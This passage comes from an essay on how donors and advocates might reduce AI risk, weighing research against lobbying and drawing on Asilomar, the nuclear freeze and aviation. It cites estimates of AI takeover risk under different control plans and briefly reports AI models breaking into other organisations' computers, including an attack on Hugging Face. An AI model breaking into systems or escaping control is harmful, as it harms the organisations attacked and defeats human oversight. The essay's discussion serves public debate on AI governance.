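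Advocacy may also receive less money because it works less well. In the experiments by Camp and colleagues, lobbyists' briefings had little effect on legislators. Dickens acknowledges that some past advocacy backfired because warnings about AI's importance encouraged people to build it. He thinks advocates can avoid this by emphasising the danger. Others fear that regulation would slow careful companies more than reckless ones, which is a reason to prefer international rules but not to abandon advocacy.

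The review is also more than a year old. Anthropic has since given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, for public education and policy work (Anthropic, 2026). That is about 130 times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025. But a watchdog that wants to stay independent of Anthropic can't take Anthropic's money, so small donors still have funding gaps to fill.

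Other funders support different work. Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Coefficient Giving's spending partly reflects the limits on political grants, so it may value advocacy more than its budget suggests. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours efforts to restrict AI, including liability laws and off-switches.

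Individual donors disagree too. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) reports gifts of $100,000 to Apart Research and $50,000 to a research group whose leader's thinking the donor respected. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) values technical research outside the mainstream as well as groups that influence AI policy.

Advocacy is probably the better choice for a donor with no special knowledge of a research group, because large funders can more easily pay for the research. But donors can't easily tell good lobbying from bad, since much of it happens in private.

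### A fund or a single group?

Donors who give to a fund don't have to judge organisations on their own, but many funds don't want small gifts. Coefficient looks for donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview's private funds require more than $100,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, a common choice for smaller donors, closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts donations but had not published any of its grants by 1 November.

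Manifund also takes small gifts. Donors can choose a project or let an experienced grantmaker choose. Some good small projects go unfunded. Grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants this summer. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. The average grant was about $30,000, so thirty people giving $1,000 each could have paid for another one.

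Choosing a single group makes sense for a donor who knows something the big funders don't. Mowshowitz advises people to give where they have this kind of local knowledge. A teacher, for example, might know that a former student runs an excellent AI policy group at a nearby university. But people overrate their friends, so it helps to ask someone who has worked with the group and has no reason to flatter it.

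A single group can also fail. In *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), Dickens listed the Center for AI Policy among his top five. It was mostly defunct by September 2025. More donations might have saved it, but a donor to a group at risk of closing should ask how much it needs to survive the year and how much it has raised.

### Now or later?

Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand before the expected wave of donations arrives. A donor who instead invested $1,000 at 7% a year would have $1,145 after two years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if a dollar donated then does at least 87% as much good as a dollar donated now.

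That may not be true of a research group that Anthropic's employees are about to fund generously, but it might be true of a watchdog that refuses their money. For lobbying, the legislative calendar matters more, because a gift that arrives after the vote is too late.

Someone who wants the tax deduction now but hasn't chosen a charity can use a donor-advised fund, though this is a poor choice if they might later decide to fund lobbying.

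### When a small gift is worth more than its size

Some groups want many donors as well as a lot of money. The Secure AI Project, which lobbies for AI safety laws, welcomes gifts of any size from individuals because they show broader support, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. Legislators can more easily dismiss a group with one rich backer than a group with 2,000 supporters.

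Small gifts can also help a charity keep its legal status. Many charities must show that at least a third of their support comes from the public. Under the usual test, each private donor's gifts count only up to 2% of the charity's total support, so very little of a $10 million gift may count, while a $1,000 gift counts in full.

Legal limits on gifts to candidates and political action committees have a similar effect. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation told Dickens that its political committee depends on small donors even though the organisation is well funded.

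Not every group benefits in this way. ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more when the essay on 501(c)(4)s appeared. Epoch AI names only donors who give at least $70,000, so small gifts do little to make it look independent. A donor who wants to help in this way can check whether the group publishes how many supporters it has.

### What $1,000 might do

Suppose that a researcher costs a nonprofit $100 an hour, including overheads, and an advocate costs $75. These are invented but plausible figures. A $1,000 gift might then buy the following:

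| | Research group | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|
| What it pays for | 10 hours of research | 13 hours of work, or about three meetings with legislators' aides, including preparation |
| Who might have paid anyway | Coefficient or another foundation | Fewer funders, especially for lobbying |
| Weak evidence of success | The group publishes a paper | The group holds many meetings |
| Better evidence | A company or government institute starts using the method | An aide confirms that the group's briefing led to an amendment |
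| Sign that the gift added little | A company publishes the same result a month later | The legislator had already planned the amendment |

Tax deductions can narrow the difference in cost between research and advocacy. From 2026, a single American who doesn't itemise deductions can deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts to charities. At a 22% tax rate, giving $1,000 to a research charity costs that person $780 and pays for about ten hours of research. The same $780 given to a 501(c)(4), which isn't deductible, would pay for about ten hours of advocacy. People who itemise can't deduct gifts up to 0.5% of their income, so someone who earns $200,000 and gives only $1,000 saves no tax by giving to either kind of organisation.

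The larger difference is what would have happened without the gift. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. If they would have covered any gap in its budget, a $1,000 gift frees $1,000 for their next-best project. That may still be useful, but it doesn't add ten hours of work at FAR.AI.

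Nobody can trace a result to one particular $1,000, but a donor can judge what the group achieved over the whole year. If an advocacy group spends $1 million that year and its only success is one good amendment, a $1,000 donation paid for a thousandth of that amendment. Before giving again, the donor should ask what the group would do with 10% more money. The donor should also ask which of last year's projects failed, because a group that can't name a failure probably isn't checking whether its projects work.

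### Taking a company job to donate the pay

Some people consider working at an AI company mainly to give away their salary and shares. Anthropic's scheme makes this look attractive. A new engineer who donates $100,000 in shares each year would direct $200,000 to charity after the match, enough to employ one researcher at the cost assumed above.

The donation has to do more good than the job does harm. If a new research post is worth 100 points of safety a year, and there is an even chance that another funder would have paid for it, the gift adds about 50 points on average, plus whatever good that funder does with the money it saves. On the same invented scale, the capabilities engineer in the earlier example added 20 to 70 points of harm a year, depending on how easily the company could have hired someone else. The net effect ranges from a gain of 30 points to a loss of 20, before counting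 any good the other funder does with its savings.

If the same engineer gave $100,000 from a job outside AI, with no match, the gift would add about 25 points and the job would do no comparable harm. Working at the AI company is therefore only slightly better in the good case and much worse in the bad one.

Donating shares also doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The engineer can give more when the company's value rises, so they have a reason to doubt any law that would lower that value. Selling the shares as soon as the rules allow would weaken that motive, and letting an independent adviser choose the recipients would make it harder for the engineer to favour groups that are friendly to the company. But Astralis would still refuse the money, and METR might too if the engineer worked with it.

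People who already work at an AI company have good reason to donate, especially while the company matches their gifts. The case for taking a capabilities job solely to donate is weak. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and someone a frontier company wants to hire may be one of the people those projects need.

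## Whether safety depends on a few organisations or on the wider public

A donor's choice between a research group and a campaign depends partly on who they think will make AI safe. Some people expect a few thousand specialists and officials to do it. Others think companies and governments will ignore the specialists until voters make them listen.

### Why a few people might be enough

Much of the technical work requires rare skills and access to a model that its developer is still training. One approach from Anthropic is to audit a model repeatedly during training. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the researchers look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. Voters can demand that a company do this, but only its staff, or outsiders it gives access to the model, can carry it out.

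A small group also makes most of the political decisions. The head of a French think tank that briefs governments on AI argued in 2026 that the beliefs of about 100 to 1,000 people would determine how seriously the world treats the danger. A small organisation can reach some of them. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a disastrous race to superintelligence, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It doesn't seem to have persuaded him to support regulation, since he has praised working with companies instead.

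Relying on a few decision-makers also favours whoever gets the most meetings with them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Only four of the thirty members of Canada's AI strategy task force focused on safety, according to one of those four in *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026).

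### Could public pressure make things worse?

AI is unpopular enough that people could use it in other political fights. Only 26% of American voters feel positive about it and 46% feel negative, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects that once AI becomes a leading issue, the most popular arguments against it will draw on whatever already divides people, such as lost jobs or Trump's closeness to technology companies. Voters may then know that AI is risky but misunderstand how, and demand laws that don't address the worst dangers. The Ohio towns that banned data centres fit this pattern.

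*AI populism's warning shots* (2026) argues that caring a lot about AI no longer goes with knowing a lot about it. It also describes how Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre, woke to 13 gunshots and a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS".

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, worries that early rules will last even if they turn out to be wrong. He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years above 80%, but he told 80,000 Hours that people are far from understanding the problem and that early choices about regulation limit later ones. For example, open-source models might protect the public from an imbalance of power with the AI companies, and a law restricting them today could remove that protection before anyone knew it was needed. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, summarises Ball's alternative as layered technical defences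 and private governance.

Ball is willing to wait partly because he thinks an AI system is unlikely to turn on humanity. Someone who puts that risk at 25% has to weigh a bad law against a far worse outcome. Waiting creates path dependency too, because companies use the time to build data centres, win customers and gain money for lobbying. Legislators can reduce the problem Ball raises by giving a law an expiry date. They can also start with audits and incident reports, which produce information without requiring anyone to build a model in a particular way.

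### Safety measures that nobody requires

The head of the French think tank believes AI safety mainly lacks political will, because companies don't use measures experts already know. In mid-2026, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic its highest score, 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59%.

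Buck Shlegeris, who imagined ten worried people inside an indifferent company, has changed his mind in a similar direction. He used to think that solving misalignment would take brilliant new insights. He now thinks about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would probably deal with most of the problem. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or willingness to carry out.

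The gap between 35% and 59% is good evidence of neglect, since at least one company already does each of those things. The remaining 41 points are harder to interpret, because some may need research that nobody has done. The head of the think tank accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably. He also acknowledges a conflict of interest, because his organisation's work is briefing policymakers.

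Political will doesn't have to come from the public. Much of his advice is to hold more meetings with officials, including repeat meetings, which is a job for specialists. The reason to involve voters is that businesses usually get their way when the public isn't paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters ignored the subject, but lost much of that advantage when the subject became prominent.

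*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, but questions whether pressure from voters can produce effective safeguards if it is only intermittent.

### What political will might be worth

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has tried to estimate how much political will would reduce the risk. In 2025 he described four main plans, each suited to a different level of effort:

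| Plan | Who is trying | Time it buys for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which treats a longer American lead as a national security priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, which is willing to spend its lead over rivals on safety | Two to nine months |
| D | Perhaps ten people inside a company that doesn't take the risk very seriously | Very little |

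Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D, which is roughly today's world, and 7% under Plan A. He guessed these figures after considering how much time and effort would go into safety under each plan. Much of the benefit of Plan A comes from giving specialists time to develop and apply safeguards, so it needs both political will and technical work.

Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. He helped write AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which describes a version of the plan in detail. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, companies publish all their AI research, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. For that project, he estimated the risk at about 19% under Plan A and still 45% under Plan D. Moving from D to A would therefore cut the risk by 58%. His first estimate implied a cut of 84%, which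 would now require a nearly ideal Plan A.

His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo similarly puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The team estimates a 5–20% chance that anything like Plan A will happen.

On Greenblatt's newer figures, a campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the risk of takeover by 0.26 percentage points, more than twice the effect assumed earlier for the hypothetical testing law. But this calculation probably overstates the campaign's effect. Governments that signed a Plan A deal might have done so because an accident had frightened them, and the accident would have made companies more careful anyway.

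### Who gets to accept the risk?

The Plan A team doesn't expect the company that wins the race to slow down by itself. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company will make a small sacrifice. *AI 2040* also warns that even if a company did align a superintelligence, a tiny group of people, or just one person, could end up controlling the world's most powerful technology.

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues had already objected that the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform people at more and more tasks, tends to concentrate power and decisions in an engineering elite. On this view, people deserve a say in a risk to their lives even if the engineers understand it better.

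People let experts decide some matters of life and death, such as which medicines are safe to sell, through regulators that get their powers from elected legislatures and that courts can overrule. No comparable body decides whether a company may build a superintelligence. A national vote wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a farmer in Kenya shares the risk from a model built in California but can't vote in US elections.

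### Making society harder to damage

A third position puts less weight on what happens inside AI companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly treat capabilities as almost the only thing that matters.

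They also expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they argue that society can't rely only on aligning models and keeping them out of the wrong hands. It must also be able to withstand misuse and mistakes. They call this resilience the most neglected defence. The argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

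People outside AI research and politics can help by making their own organisations more resilient. A water company can keep its staff trained to run the pumps by hand, and a hospital can practise working without its computers. Hugging Face, which detected the July attack itself, is a good example of a prepared organisation, but many others are less prepared. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

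Resilience may not stay neglected for long. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to help society cope with AI, according to Woollaston's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026). The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) reports that most respondents to an expert survey wanted a coordinated programme led by institutions.

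The approach is least convincing against a system that can outthink everyone trying to contain it, since measures such as hand-operated pumps would not stop a superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they have begun testing it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, which is wise because such results can go out of date within months.

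### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists are the usual example of experts who restrained themselves. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied. The following February about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stronger containment for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for the research it funded.

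The public got involved later, when Harvard planned a new laboratory for such work. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a pause in the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer, to study the question. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the board, wrote about the wider controversy in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). After months of hearing from scientists on both sides, the residents recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, which the council made law in 1977. The residents needed experts to explain the risk, but could judge for themselves how much of it the city should accept.

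The historian Susan Wright is more critical of the scientists. In *Molecular Politics* (1994) she argues that they narrowed the issue to laboratory hazards and that researchers later helped defeat bills that would have bound industry too.

AI developers would find Asilomar hard to repeat. The National Institutes of Health could withhold grants from researchers who broke its rules, and almost nobody was yet making money from recombinant DNA. The dangerous microbes that scientists feared also never appeared, so officials soon relaxed the rules. AI companies don't depend on government grants and have enormous sums at stake. Their models have also already broken into other organisations' computers.

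### The nuclear freeze

An expert started the campaign for a nuclear freeze, but public support made it influential. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. Ten states held referendums on a freeze that autumn, and voters in nine of them supported it. The House of Representatives passed a weakened, non-binding freeze resolution in 1983. The two governments never agreed to a freeze, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed the idea, won 49 states in the 1984 presidential election.

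The campaign may have succeeded in other ways. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), credits the wider peace movement with pushing Reagan towards arms control. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) finds that public pressure helped bring his administration into talks on long-range weapons in 1982. Protesters could create a demand for talks, but the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev and on specialists who worked out how inspectors would verify it.

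The freeze was in some ways a simpler request than a limit on AI. Two governments owned nearly all the weapons, and they could count many of the missiles by satellite. Private companies own most advanced AI, and more than a billion people find it useful.

Kokotajlo points out other differences that make a deal on AI more attractive. A country's own nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to turn on it, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator. He thinks superintelligence could threaten a country in both ways, so its citizens have reason to want limits on their own country as well as its rivals.

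### Aviation

Early airlines wanted regulation because the public was afraid to fly. In 1926 Congress gave the federal government the job of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating crashes. Later reforms often followed disasters. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration.

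Experts did most of the patient work of making flying safer. Investigators traced the causes of crashes, and engineers changed designs. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA with some protection from punishment. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22.

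Public pressure kept safety on the agenda, but it didn't always produce the right rule. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, the victims' families lobbied for a law that Congress passed the next year. It led to a rule that airline co-pilots must normally have 1,500 hours of flying experience, though both pilots in the crash already had more than that. The rule is still in force, which is the kind of lasting mistake Ball fears. But the same law also dealt with training and fatigue, which were more relevant to the crash.

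Leaving safety to experts can fail too. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that tests alone can't show that modern airliners are as reliable as they are. The industry achieved that reliability by studying many crashes and changing its designs slowly. AI companies replace their models every few months, and nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Smaller AI failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are more like plane crashes, because investigators can study them if companies allow it.

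### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies have also asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang and colleagues, describes turning the popular suggestions into a set of principles and training a small model on them. About half the ideas matched the principles Anthropic already used. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

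Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from this project to the principles it used for its Claude 3 models. But the participants could not require this. Researchers screened their suggestions and decided how to use them in training, and Anthropic chose what to adopt in its products.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out ways of collecting public views. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult prompts. It compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. OpenAI changed some passages where the two differed, but it decided which suggestions to leave out.

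In these exercises, the public was asked how a model should behave, but not whether the companies should build more powerful models, the question on which public opinion would constrain the companies most.

Governments can ask that broader question through a citizens' assembly, where randomly chosen people hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Belgium brought together 60 residents to discuss AI in 2024, but their conclusions were only advisory. An Irish assembly on abortion had more influence. In 2017 its 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban. Parliament called a referendum, and two-thirds of voters agreed to lift the ban in 2018. An assembly on AI would have a better chance of changing policy if legislators promised beforehand to vote on its proposals.

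### How insiders and outsiders affect each other

Insiders and outsiders often need each other. The failed campaign for SB 1047 in California probably helped SB 53 pass, but without the academics' report the campaigners might have had to fight over the rejected bill again. When Jacob Coxon spoke out publicly, people took his warning seriously because he had worked at Anthropic.

Insiders can make outsiders' work harder by understating what they believe. About ten civil society groups, most of which had called for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risk because the groups feared that officials would dismiss the whole document if it did. The French think tank refused to sign and sent its own submission.

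Caution may be sensible in a first meeting, but if every group is cautious, officials will think few people are worried. The United Nations received 1,534 submissions for its Global Dialogue on AI governance. Only about 7% raised concerns such as loss of control, and fewer than 1% discussed extinction or a comparable disaster.

Companies can also cite their safety teams as a reason they shouldn't be regulated. Employees can weaken that argument by saying publicly that their own work isn't enough, as more than 1,100 did when they petitioned the US government in July.

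Outsiders can also make insiders' work harder. A safety researcher may find it harder to share information with an evaluator if managers expect it to end up in a hostile campaign. Officials may also stop inviting an organisation that they start to see as a pressure group. Groups can reduce these problems by specialising. One that depends on access can provide technical evidence, while another makes the public demands that would put the first group's access at risk. The experiments on radical and moderate groups suggest that this can sometimes help the moderates.

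Specialising works badly if the groups make incompatible demands. More than 200 of the submissions to the United Nations called for "red lines", limits that AI developers may never cross, so these could be a starting point for a shared demand. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons united hundreds of organisations behind a ban, and 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty in 2017, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. A treaty on AI would have the same weakness unless campaigners won over the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.
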